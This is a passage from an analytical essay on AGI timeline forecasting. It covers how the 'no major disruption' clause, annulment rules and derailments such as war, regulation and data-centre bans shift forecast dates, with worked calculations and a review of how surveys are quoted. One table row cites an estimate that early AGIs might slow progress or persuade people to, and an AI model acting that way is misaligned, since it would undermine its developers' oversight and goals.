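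A Metaculus question with a lower bar provides some evidence for this. In July 2025, the median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was May 2027, almost three years earlier than the main question's median at the start of that year. Yet the share beyond its upper bound was 1.5%, nearly the same as for the main question. If the tail mainly reflected doubts about whether AGI was technically possible, it should have been noticeably smaller for the easier target. A small risk of catastrophe would produce similar tails for both questions, but so would a habit among forecasters of leaving a percent or two at the end of the scale without much thought.

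Forecasters may also just be inconsistent. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters about the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined purely as a certain jump in world economic output. The median answer was 3.8%. In the same survey, the median for the same jump by 2100 was 3%, although 30 extra years can't make it less likely. The experts' medians were 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. If people give contradictory answers within one survey because a label has changed, a gap between two websites is not very surprising.

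### Growth after a collapse

The definition in that survey required world economic output in some year to exceed 115% of the highest output in "any full prior year". Using the previous peak as the baseline helps exclude recoveries from catastrophes, which could raise output by more than 15% in a single year without any help from AI.

Suppose output is 100 before a war and then changes as follows:

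| Year | Output | Growth on the previous year | Output compared with the previous peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 60 | −40% | 60% |
| 1 | 75 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 92 | 23% | 92% |
| 3 | 104 | 13% | 104% |
| 4 | 107 | 3% | 103% |

Under the simple test, the first year after the war would count as the arrival of transformative AI, though people were mostly repairing factories and going back to work. None of these years counts under the previous-peak rule, because rebuilding what already existed can bring output back to 100, but exceeding 115 within a year of that requires something new.

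The question also needs no annulment clause. If a catastrophe keeps output below its previous peak until the deadline, the question resolves No, so forecasters should account for that risk to the extent that they expect to be scored. However, growth from any cause counts, so a boom from another technology would count as much as one from AI.

The rule can also delay recognition of real AI-driven growth. If a war halved world output from 100 to 50 and AI then rebuilt the economy at 30% a year, output would rise to 65, 84.5, 110 and 143. It would pass its old peak in the third year, but by only 10%, so the question wouldn't resolve Yes until the fourth, well after people living through the growth would have noticed it.

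## Which setbacks and accelerations does each condition leave out?

The AI Impacts clause removes only "negative" disruptions, so respondents who follow it exactly leave out major setbacks, such as a war that closes laboratories, but still allow for any acceleration. That includes AI systems that speed up AI research, and a government crash programme, because extra money for AI is not negative for science.

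Annulment rules also tend to leave out setbacks but not accelerations. A platform might cancel an AGI question because a catastrophe came first, but it seems unlikely to cancel one because a government spent heavily to get AGI early. A question that resolves to the date AGI arrives, with no annulment rule or other condition, includes both.

### Nine events under three conditions

In the table, "excluded" means forecasters should leave the event out of their answer. The entries for the survey clause are judgements, because AI Impacts gave respondents no examples, and are based on reading "negative" as negative for science. The annulment column shows which events would be excluded under a rule that cancels the question if an event kills at least a tenth of the world's population before AGI arrives, though the date question has no such rule.

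| Event | Survey clause | Annulment | Date question | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Excluded | Excluded if deadly enough | Included, if forecasters expect to be scored | A large one would stop most research |
| Severe pandemic | Unclear | Excluded if deadly enough | Included, if forecasters expect to be scored | COVID hardly slowed AI, but a far deadlier disease might |
| War over Taiwan | Probably excluded | Included unless it escalates | Included | It would cut off chips, but probably kill far less than a tenth of humanity |
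| Export controls | Unclear | Included | Included | They hold back some countries or companies while others carry on |
| Licensing regime or moratorium | Licensing unclear, moratorium probably excluded | Included | Included | Licensing delays releases, while a moratorium stops research on purpose |
| Investment bust | Unclear | Included | Included | Research would slow down but not stop |
| Local bans on data centres | Probably included | Included | Included | Companies can build elsewhere |
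| Government crash programme | Included | Included | Included | It is not negative for science |
| AI automating AI research | Included | Included | Included | It speeds up science and is part of AI research |

The survey clause excludes more scenarios than the annulment rule. A war over Taiwan or a moratorium could delay AGI by years without killing anywhere near a tenth of humanity. A forecaster on the platform therefore has to allow for both, while a survey respondent can probably ignore them. As a result, two dates that both "assume no catastrophe" can cover quite different risks.

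The last two rows are the same under all three conditions, but a crash programme could still affect the survey and Metaculus differently. Survey respondents estimate when HLMI will exist, so a secret government system would count. Metaculus' main question requires a public announcement, so the same system would count only once the government revealed it. If there were only unconfirmed rumours, Metaculus might have to resolve the question as Ambiguous. Secrecy could delay the recorded date even if the programme brought AGI itself forward.

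### An order, 41 votes and a speed-up

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, but did not affect its other models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day, 19 days after the order.

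Few respondents would call this a major disruption of science. It lasted less than three weeks, other capable models remained available, and the HLMI question is about what machines can do, not who may use them. The main reason to hesitate is that the order also locked out some of Anthropic's own staff, which may have slowed research there a little.

A licensing regime that worked the same way would be harder to classify. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company was defending its own product, and research could continue without new deployments, although AI companies pay for research partly by selling access to their models. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) describes a milder version already in place, a voluntary framework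 under which the government can vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also temporarily limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the administration's request. A 30-day wait would barely affect a forecast for 2047, but a government that could refuse a licence indefinitely might delay AGI by years.

The June order also had a small lasting effect. To block the technique that had alarmed the government, Anthropic trained a new safety filter, which flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. People who use Fable 5 for AI research may lose a little time as a result. Slowdowns this small belong in the forecast under every condition, because nobody would call them major.

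The second case is a series of local votes on 3 November 2026, when voters in ten US states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that all but one went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres.

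None of these votes is a major disruption on its own. Ohio already has more than 200 data centres, and a company that can't build in Piqua can try another county or state. But the bans could spread. Trapnell notes that in a poll a month earlier, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, who went on to win the Texas governorship, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

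If a dozen large states did the same, computing power would probably become scarcer and more expensive. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about halving five inputs to AI progress, respondents thought progress would have slowed the most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and the least if researchers' effort or progress in algorithms had been halved.

The word "major" is hard to apply to a series of small events like the votes. A respondent who considers each ban separately will find nothing major to exclude and will keep the entire backlash in the forecast, while one who treats the backlash as a single event may exclude all of it. The two could give different dates even if they agree about what will happen in every town in Ohio.

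The third case is an acceleration. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a system completes on half its attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written in early 2026, put the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still roughly tenfold a year.

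This acceleration is large enough to be "major", and some people might call it a disruption, but it stays in the forecast because it isn't negative for science. It may not be an example of AI automating AI research, though. The essay predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning, a training method, took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. This suggests that much of the speed-up came from companies spending more on that method, which is an ordinary part of AI research.

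Automation could add much more. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which AI agents take over AI research and compress many years of progress into months. The 2023 survey respondents could include this in their HLMI dates, but they don't seem to have expected it soon. Grace and colleagues report that the pooled forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years. That is only five years before the pooled date for HLMI. So the 2047 date probably reflects little automated research, even though the clause doesn't exclude it.

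### Events that cut both ways

The clause is hardest to apply to events that both help and harm AI research. For example, a war over Taiwan would cut off chips but also encourage military spending on AI, and a forecaster who assumes no war leaves out both effects.

Most people who have considered how a war over Taiwan would affect AI progress seem to expect the harm to outweigh the benefit. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* is a small play-money market on Manifold about whether the disruption to the chip industry would matter more than the boost from military research. Traders gave an 18% chance that a war would bring AGI closer. One commenter argued that a war would probably be too short for military research to make up for the lost chips. Another objected that nobody could ever check the answer, because we can observe only one history. If the war comes before Metaculus' AGI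 question resolves, the market's creator plans to use that question as the measure. That would show how forecasters reacted to the war, which may differ from its effect on AI research.

The clause excludes only *negative* disruptions, so respondents who follow it exactly leave out the war if they expect it to slow AI research and count it if they expect it to speed research up. The possibility of war can therefore only make their dates earlier. A respondent who agrees with the Manifold traders might do both, leaving out the 82% of wars that delay AGI and counting the 18% that speed it up.

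A respondent could also leave out only the harmful part of the war. Suppose a war would delay AGI by eight years through lost chips and bring it forward by three years through military spending, for a net delay of five years. Compared with a forecast that includes the war, leaving out the whole war makes AGI five years earlier. Leaving out only the lost chips makes it eight years earlier, which is three years earlier than if there had been no war. This is a strained reading of the clause, because it means imagining a war that produces research budgets but no damage. But a forecaster might come close to it by setting aside an invasion while assuming that governments will keep racing each other to build AI.

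The expectation of a war can have effects even if the war never happens. The first commenter on the Manifold market noted that the expectation of an invasion is already encouraging innovation in drones. Respondents who exclude the war should still count such preparations, so they would leave out the damage and wartime spending but include the spending that came before.

It is also unclear whether the war counts as an event "outside AI research". The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China might well escalate over Taiwan before its leaders pay serious attention to AI. In that case, the war would be an ordinary derailment. But the essay also notes that the two timelines overlap considerably, and that developments in AI could affect whether and when China decides to invade. If rapid progress in AI provoked the invasion, AI research would have helped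 to cause its own setback. To exclude the war, a forecaster would then have to imagine that China's leaders saw the same progress and did not invade.

Several other events in the table have mixed effects. Export controls could push the countries they target to develop their own chips. A moratorium in one country could send researchers and money to another. These benefits would usually be smaller than the harm, at least at first, but they make it harder to decide whether an event counts as "negative".

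### What Metaculus users list

Metaculus lets users attach "key factors" to a question and vote on how much each one matters. On the main AGI question, a Taiwan war and strong US regulation had the most votes in early 2026. A respondent to the AI Impacts survey might well treat both as derailments and leave them out, but forecasters on the Metaculus question have to allow for them.

A Taiwan war also came first on the easier question about "weakly general" AI, with 27 votes in October 2025. The Metaculus page lists the war's impact as "Earlier", as if it would speed up AI. Some of the other labels are clearly wrong. The page lists more reliable AI agents and longer contracts for computing power as "later", though both should bring AI sooner. But "later" makes sense for delays to electricity connections and permits, and for export controls on chips, so a reader can't correct the labels by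 swapping "earlier" and "later".

The "Earlier" label for a Taiwan war is probably a mistake too, because the Manifold traders thought a war was much more likely to delay AGI. Some voters may have had military spending in mind, but the vote counts show only that users consider the war important, not which way they expect it to move the date.

The votes are also a weak measure of importance. The runner-up, with 22 votes, was an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, which is presumably a joke. Permit delays and export controls had no votes. A war is easier to picture than refused permits slowly adding up, so it may get more attention than its share of the risk deserves. If survey respondents think the same way, they will take "major negative disruption" to mean a war or a pandemic, and their forecasts will still account for gradual obstacles by default.

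### Does the asymmetry matter?

One defence of the clause is that it can assume no collapse without also assuming no acceleration. AI researchers know little about wars and pandemics, but automated research and new sources of funding are much closer to their work, so there is less reason to exclude those. The date of AGI also hardly matters if a catastrophe has ended civilisation, whereas no acceleration makes the question pointless. Excluding only disruptions also makes it easier for readers to turn the survey's date into an all-things-considered forecast, because they don't have to adjust for excluded accelerations as well.

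This defence works well for extinction or the collapse of civilisation. It is less convincing for milder setbacks, which leave the question meaningful and often have an obvious positive counterpart, such as a boom for an investment bust or a crash programme for a moratorium. An AI researcher who can't predict whether Congress will ban large training runs probably can't predict whether it will fund them either. If ignorance of politics justifies leaving out the ban, it equally justifies leaving out the crash programme.

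The objection to excluding setbacks but not accelerations is that it makes forecast dates too early, even when the two are equally likely. Suppose AGI will take 20 years in the ordinary course of research, with a 20% chance of a setback that adds ten years, a 20% chance of an acceleration that saves ten years, and a 60% chance of neither.

| What the forecast includes | Average wait for AGI |
|---|---|
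| Derailments and accelerants | 20 years |
| Neither | 20 years |
| Accelerants only | 18 years |

The forecast with only accelerants is two years earlier than the other two. The median stays at 20 years in all three forecasts in this simple example, but with a realistic spread of dates it would usually move as well. Strictly, the survey's date estimates when AGI will arrive given current trends plus a chance of acceleration, though a reader might take it as an estimate for current trends alone. This bias is separate from the one towards early dates caused by reading the condition literally, and it would remain even if every respondent simply imagined a world without catastrophes.

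Derailments may also be common in the futures where AGI comes late. Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024) asks for the chance of reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. In October 2025, the forecast from 99 people was 5%. At about the same time, forecasters on the main AGI question gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive after June 2045. If the chance of no AGI by 2050 was roughly 20%, about three quarters of those futures would include a major global conflict. This calculation is rough because the two questions had different forecasters and may define AGI differently. The conflict also need not be the reason for the delay. Still, the estimate suggests that a condition excluding major wars would affect most of the futures in which AGI is slow to arrive.

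The size of the bias depends on whether respondents consider accelerations at all. In 2023, many probably gave them little thought, judging by the late dates they forecast for automating machine-learning research. The asymmetry therefore had little effect on those respondents' forecasts.

The no-disruption clause could do more harm in a survey carried out now. AI researchers have since seen progress accelerate, a government order two models off the market, and voters turn against data centres. Respondents who follow the clause would give earlier dates because of the acceleration, but might leave out the chance that the orders and bans grow into a major disruption. If the 50% date then came out earlier than 2047, the clause could account for part of the change, even though its wording had stayed the same.

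## How far would a published date move if the removed events were put back?

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that permanently prevents advanced AI. Accounting for that risk moves the 2047 survey date to about 2052 if respondents imagined a world without catastrophes, and to about 2073 if they took the condition literally. A forecast of AGI in five years moves two to seven months later.

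These figures and the others below are illustrative unless they come from a named source. They use the constant-hazard formulas given earlier, which treat AGI and catastrophe as independent.

### Permanent derailments

The survey date was 24 years away in 2023. If that is a median that assumes no catastrophe, the hazard for AGI is 2.9% a year, as before. Adding a catastrophe hazard of 1% a year means AGI comes first in 2.9/3.9 of futures, or 74%. The probability that AGI has arrived then rises towards 74% rather than 100%, and passes 50% after 28.8 years, 4.8 years later than the survey date.

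If the 24 years is a median conditional on no catastrophe coming before AGI, the 2.9% is the combined hazard for AGI and catastrophe. In that case, AGI accounts for 1.9 percentage points of the hazard, and the all-things-considered median is 50 years. About half of the 26-year shift comes from removing the condition, since a 1.9% hazard gives a median of 37 years even in a world without catastrophes. The rest comes from adding the catastrophes back.

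The table shows the all-things-considered median, in years, that corresponds to each published median.

| Catastrophe hazard per year | 24 years, catastrophe-removed | 24 years, no-catastrophe-first | 5 years, catastrophe-removed | 5 years, no-catastrophe-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26.1 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 28.8 | 50.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 2% | 38.3 | Never reaches 50% | 5.4 | 6.3 |

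For the survey date, how respondents read the condition can matter more than the size of the risk. At a risk of 1% a year, switching from one reading to the other moves the corrected median by 21 years. Doubling the risk to 2% moves it by about 10 years if respondents imagined catastrophes away. An analyst would therefore probably gain more from finding out how respondents understood the question than from refining an estimate of nuclear risk.

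Putting catastrophes back would change the five-year forecast little, because there is so little time for one to happen before AGI. Under the catastrophe-removed reading, with a 1% annual risk, the chance that a catastrophe comes before AGI is 26% on the 24-year timeline and 7% on the five-year one. In December 2026, Metaculus' median was about 3.4 years away. The Metaculus question has no disruption clause, but even if every forecaster had ignored catastrophes, adding a 1% annual risk would delay that median by only about four weeks.

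### Delays

Most derailments would only delay AGI. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI research halts two years from now and resumes five years later at its old pace.

On the timeline with a five-year median, AGI has a 24% chance of arriving before the halt would begin. In the 30% of futures with a halt, that probability stays at 24% until year 7, while in the other 70% it keeps rising. The overall probability reaches 50% after 6.8 years, when the probability in the futures without a halt reaches 61%. The same calculation moves the 24-year median to 25.6 years. The halt adds 1.8 years to the shorter median and 1.6 years to the longer one, increases of 36% and 7%.

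The next table compares this with a 30% chance that research stops in year 2 and never resumes.

| Published median | With a five-year halt | With a permanent stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6.8 years | 6.8 years |
| 24 years | 25.6 years | 40.6 years |

On the five-year timeline, the median is the same whether a halt would last five years or be permanent, because the forecast passes 50% before a five-year halt would have ended. Someone who needs only the median therefore doesn't have to decide whether a ban or a war would stop research permanently. That decision still affects the rest of the curve, which eventually reaches 100% if a halt would be temporary but levels off at 77% if it would be permanent. On the 24-year timeline, the median differs by 15 years depending on whether research ever resumes.

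A complete halt is also an extreme assumption. If research continued at half speed for those five years, the five-year median would move to about 5.6 years instead of 6.8.

### One published set of derailment estimates

These corrections need estimates of how likely each derailment is. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders provide some in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, the contest essay mentioned earlier. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is deployed at scale. They multiply the probabilities of ten steps, five of which are avoiding a derailment. The last row of the table gives the product of those five probabilities.

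| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it, 2043 deadline | Chance of avoiding it, 2100 deadline | Reasoning for 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% | A guess that governments would probably not stall AI, despite fears about jobs and security |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | 95% | A guess that early AGIs probably wouldn't slow progress or persuade people to |
| War | 70% | 90% | A 40% chance of severe war, and a 75% chance that it pushes AGI past the deadline |
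| Pandemic | 90% | 95% | A 5% chance of delay from a natural pandemic and 5% from an engineered one |
| Depression | 95% | 98% | A 10% chance of a depression, half of which would cause enough delay |
| All five | 38% | 72% | |

The essay therefore implies a 62% chance of at least one derailment by 2043. However, its very low forecast comes mainly from the five technical steps, which alone give a probability of 1.1%. The derailments reduce it to 0.4%. Progress since 2023 has made the technical estimates look much too pessimistic, but the derailment estimates are based mostly on separate evidence about wars, diseases and politics.

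The 2043 figures mostly reflect the risk of delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if transformative AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably arrive in the last five years before then, so a delay of even a few years could push it past 2043. By 2100 there would be time to recover from a war or depression that stopped work for decades. The 2100 figures are therefore closer to the risk of permanent derailment, and a 28% chance over 77 years is a risk of about 0.4% a year. If the survey's respondents assumed there would be no catastrophes, adding back a risk of that size would move the 2047 date by less than two years.

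Multiplying the survey's forecast by 38% would lower it too much. The constant-hazard curve gives a 44% chance of HLMI by 2043, and multiplying would cut that to 17%. But in many of the cases that make up the 44%, HLMI arrives well before 2043, so a short delay wouldn't push it past the deadline. In some, it arrives before the derailment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment estimates substantially. If their 62% were spread evenly over 20 years, the chance of a derailment in the first five would be about 22%, so the 30% chance of a halt used above is high even by their estimates. With a 15% chance instead, the five-year median moves to 5.7 years and the 24-year median to 24.8.

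### Are the derailments counted twice?

Critics of the essay objected that wars, pandemics and depressions cause one another, so multiplying five separate factors counts some disasters more than once. The multiplication is valid if each factor is the chance of avoiding one derailment given that the earlier ones on the list haven't happened. For example, the depression factor should cover only depressions that no war or pandemic caused.

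The estimates may not follow this rule. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based the depression figure on how rarely depressions have occurred, without subtracting any that a war might cause. Their pandemic section lists a depression as one way a pandemic could delay AGI. They defended the approach by arguing that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century seem fairly independent, though critics pointed to links between the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War.

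How much the risks overlap could make a large difference to the correction. If we treat the five figures as separate overall risks, the chance of avoiding all five events is 38% if they are independent, 70% if the less likely events happen only in futures where the most likely one does too, and 15% if no two ever happen together. Disasters tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably above 38%, which would make the correction smaller.

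The essay's war estimate has a similar problem. It relies heavily on the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan, citing a 92% share of leading-edge production in 2019. But an earlier step in the same calculation assumes that the world has massively expanded chip production. Critics argued that Taiwan would probably matter less in such a world, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that their estimate might depend too much on where factories are now.

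### Could a war speed things up?

In the essay's calculation, a severe war either delays AGI past 2043 or makes no difference. One critic gave about a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 *more* likely, close to the 18% that Manifold traders gave for a war bringing AGI closer. The critic thought this chance would be higher for a war before 2030 and almost zero for one in 2041, since military research needs time to produce results.

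Another critic extended the point to accelerants in general, such as an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each had a 5% chance of getting an otherwise too slow world to AGI by 2043, the essay's final estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. The increase is large because accelerants can act on the 98.9% probability that the technical steps are not completed in time, while derailments can only reduce the remaining 1.1%. The 5% figures may well be too high, because a world that would have missed the deadline by decades would need to speed up a great deal. But even 1% each would raise the estimate to about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that including such scenarios was reasonable and would produce much higher numbers.

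This objection is weaker for the survey, because its clause did not exclude accelerants. Respondents may already have factored them into the 2047 date, so an analyst who adjusts the date for them could be counting them twice.

### How likely is a catastrophe or a war over Taiwan?

The catastrophe estimates that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected are mostly well below 1% a year. In a 2022 tournament, the median forecast among about 30 participants was a 2% chance that nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, or roughly 0.07% a year. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 3% chance that an engineered pandemic destroys humanity or its potential within a century, or about 0.03% a year. At a total of 0.1% a year, a catastrophe-removed median of 24 years moves by less than five months, and a no-catastrophe-first median of 24 years moves by about 15 months. The 1% and 2% rows in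 the first table therefore suit people who think permanent collapse is much more likely than these forecasters did.

A war over Taiwan is far more likely, though its effect on AI would probably be temporary. In July 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extrapolated this to 36% over 15 years, or about 3% a year. The five years ended in July 2026 without an invasion, but this is only weak evidence about the forecast because it had already put peace as much more likely.

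More recent opinions differ widely. In late 2025 the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight practitioners about the next ten years. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, report that 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50% two years earlier, and that more than 40% expected another world war. These percentages are shares of respondents and don't show how likely each respondent thought the events were. The average probability of an attack on Taiwan would be about 42% if the 70% who expected one thought it 55% likely and the rest thought it 10% likely, but 80% if the two groups thought it 95% and 45% likely.

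In the same survey, 58% of respondents expected AGI by 2036. If everyone answered both questions, at least 28% must have expected both AGI and an attack on Taiwan within the decade. These respondents evidently don't think an attack would rule out AGI by then, either because AGI would come first or because the attack would do too little damage.

Experts polled by the Council on Foreign Relations, another US think tank, gave a crisis between China and Taiwan at least a 50% chance in 2026. A crisis need not involve fighting, so this figure isn't an estimate of the chance of a war that closes chip factories. The experts also judged 28 of the 30 scenarios on their list at least 50% likely within the year, which suggests they had a fairly low threshold for calling a scenario likely.

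US officials have been more relaxed about the near future. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that they consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely, because China's military preparations are delayed and Beijing hopes for a favourable result in Taiwan's 2028 election. If the pro-independence party wins again, China may then consider force. Michael DeSombre, the senior US diplomat for East Asia, went further and said investors were "overpricing the risk" of a conflict, according to Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026). DeSombre's job includes deterring such a war, so some public confidence is to be expected.

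None of the 2026 sources gives a probability of war, so the superforecasters' 3% a year is a reasonable placeholder. If at most one war happens and it halts AI research for five years, the average wait for AGI grows by 0.9 years (12%) on the five-year timeline and 2.5 years (7%) on the 24-year timeline. The short timeline again grows by a larger percentage, even though there is less time for a war to happen before AGI.

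### What constant hazards get wrong

The risk of war changes over time. In May 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2025, 29% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Those figures imply an annual risk of about 3% at first, almost 6% in the late 2020s and a little over 3% afterwards. US officials in 2026 likewise saw more danger after the 2028 election than before it. This later danger could delay AGI that is otherwise expected in 2031, but it would hardly affect a forecast of 2028.

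The yearly chance of AGI, given that it hasn't arrived yet, isn't constant either, and assuming that it is produces a long tail of late dates. If a forecaster is confident that AGI will arrive between 14 and 34 years from now, with every year equally likely, the median is still 24 years. Adding a 1% annual risk of permanent derailment moves that median to 26 years, compared with 29 under a constant chance. A 2% risk moves it to 29 years, compared with 38. Forecasters who agree on both the median and the risk of derailment can therefore need different corrections.

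Shared causes are a more serious problem. In the earlier example of a calm world and an arms race, Alice's median with war removed was 28 years, and her overall risk of war started at 2.5% a year. Her all-things-considered forecast passes 50% after 69 years, because only the arms race carries a risk of war and the calm world eventually gets AGI. Applying the formula to the 28-year median and 2.5% risk would instead give a forecast that levels off just below 50%.

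Real causes are harder to separate than an arms race and a calm world. A commenter on *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* argued that climate change led to drought and civil war in Syria, which drew in Russia, Iran and the United States and so raised the chance of both nuclear war and AGI. AI progress could also cause war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their estimate of severe war because a country that saw a rival nearing AGI might attack. The increase looks modest, though they describe it as substantial. Their final figure was 40%. Before the adjustment, they leaned towards about 30% for an attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war, which together give 30% to 37%, depending on how much the two overlap.

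Finally, the 2047 date comes from an average of many people's curves, which affects how far it would move. Suppose half of the respondents had a median of 10 years and the other half a median of 79. Their average curve would cross 50% at 24 years. Adding a 1% annual chance of derailment would move that to about 31 years, compared with 29 for a single curve with a 24-year median. The shift is larger because the late half would have many more years in which a catastrophe could come first.

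Grace and colleagues got medians of 17 and 34 years from the two question formats, and these also need different corrections. If both groups of respondents assumed no catastrophes would happen, a 1% derailment hazard moves the medians to 19 and 45 years. The gap between them grows from 17 years to 26, so the less certain the original date is, the less sense it makes to give a corrected date to the nearest year.

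## How should such forecasts be worded and quoted?

People who quote these surveys tend to leave out the condition that science continues without major disruption, even though Grace and colleagues put it in the same sentence of their abstract as the 2047 date. Of nine articles, reports and question backgrounds that discuss the surveys, six give a date for human-level AI, and none of those six mentions the condition.

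The sample is small and not random, but it suggests that stating a condition clearly isn't enough. Question writers should expect people to quote the number without the condition, and they should ask for at least one number that isn't misleading when quoted that way.

### How the condition gets lost

Three of the six dates come from the 2023 survey. RAND's summary gives 2047 without the condition. So do *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, from the business news site PYMNTS, and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. PYMNTS repeats most of the figures in the abstract, so its writers had probably seen the condition and thought it unimportant.

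AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full question, including the "no major disruption" condition, but the sentence below it that gives the 2047 date doesn't repeat the condition, so it's easy to omit the condition by copying that sentence alone.

Notes at the end of an article are even easier to lose. In *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, Roser (2023) reports that half of the experts in the 2022 survey saw even odds of human-level AI by 2061. Roser refers readers to a fold-out box for details of the study, but the World Economic Forum republished the article without the box. The article also combines the survey with Metaculus forecasts in a chart covering 1,128 people. Roser warns that the definitions of AI differ but doesn't mention that only some of the forecasts exclude disruptions.

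The other three articles give no date for human-level AI. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* are mostly about extinction. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) quotes the survey team as saying that respondents expected human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner than in 2022, depending on the phrasing. The 13-year figure is for HLMI, which was defined with the clause, and the 48-year figure is for full automation of labour, which was defined without it. The survey team itself therefore combined a conditional result and an unconditional one in a single range.

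In these articles, leaving out when respondents answered may be more misleading than leaving out the condition. In October 2025, PYMNTS wrote that researchers had released the survey "this month", which was true of the journal version, but didn't mention that respondents had answered two years earlier. The HLMI date had moved by 13 years between the previous two surveys, whereas adding back a 1% annual risk of permanent catastrophe moves the 2047 date by about five years if respondents imagined a world without catastrophes.

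Definitions also change when people paraphrase them. 80,000 Hours describes HLMI as AI that can do every task "better or more cheaply" than humans, but the survey requires both. PYMNTS interprets the gap between 2047 and 2116 as a lag between technical feasibility and social change, but both dates refer to technical feasibility.

### Survey dates in question backgrounds

The remaining two texts are background sections of Metaculus questions, which forecasters can read before they enter a forecast. In an archived copy of one question, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), the background states that half of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040. That matches Müller and Bostrom's result, which was conditional on no major disruption. The background also cites a survey whose middle range runs from 2040 to well past 2100, probably AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which used the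 same clause. The background doesn't mention the condition for either survey, and the question itself has no such condition.

Another Metaculus question is whether a global catastrophe, if one happens, will be due to AI. Its background gives 2062 as the year by which experts saw a 50% chance of human-level AI, again without stating the condition. Forecasters have to compare the risk from AI with the risk from wars, pandemics and other disasters, some of which could come before advanced AI, but the 2062 date is conditional on no such disaster getting in the way.

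Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't bias later ones. A survey median quoted in a question's background could also bias forecasts, though probably not for long. By July 2025, the median forecast on the "weakly general" question was May 2027, 13 years earlier than the date in its background.

One extra sentence in the question's background text would fix this: "Unlike this question, these surveys told respondents to assume no major disruption to science." Metaculus invites users to report misleading background text, and correcting it wouldn't be unfair to people who have already forecast, because the background doesn't normally affect how a question resolves.

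### Ways to word the question

Question writers have several options, and all of them have drawbacks. The sample wordings here and below are illustrative.

A survey can ask for the all-things-considered date, for example, "By what year is there a 50% chance that HLMI will exist, allowing for everything that could prevent, delay or hasten it, including wars and bans?" Readers can safely quote the answer on its own, but it mixes knowledge of AI with guesses about geopolitics.

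**Question writers can ask respondents to leave catastrophes out**, for example: "Imagine that no war, pandemic or other catastrophe can interrupt AI research, but that everything else is as you expect. By what year would there be a 50% chance of HLMI?" This is the best way to find out how hard researchers think AGI is to build. However, respondents may disagree about what else would be different in that world, such as whether there would still be an arms race. This wording also suits surveys better than forecasting platforms, because nobody can observe that world and score the answers.

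**A survey can ask for both a date and the chance of derailment.** It could ask, "What is the chance that something permanently prevents HLMI? If nothing does, by what year is there a 50% chance that it will exist, including any delays?" Multiplying the chance of no derailment by the conditional chance of HLMI by a given year gives an overall forecast for that year, but only if respondents take the condition literally. In the earlier example, Alice gives a 50% chance that war comes first and a 75% chance of AGI by year 50 in the futures where it doesn't, so her overall forecast is 37.5%. If she instead imagined a world without war, she would give 50% by year 50, and the product would be 25%, which is too low. The drawback is that people will probably quote the date without the chance of derailment, and on its own the date is too early.

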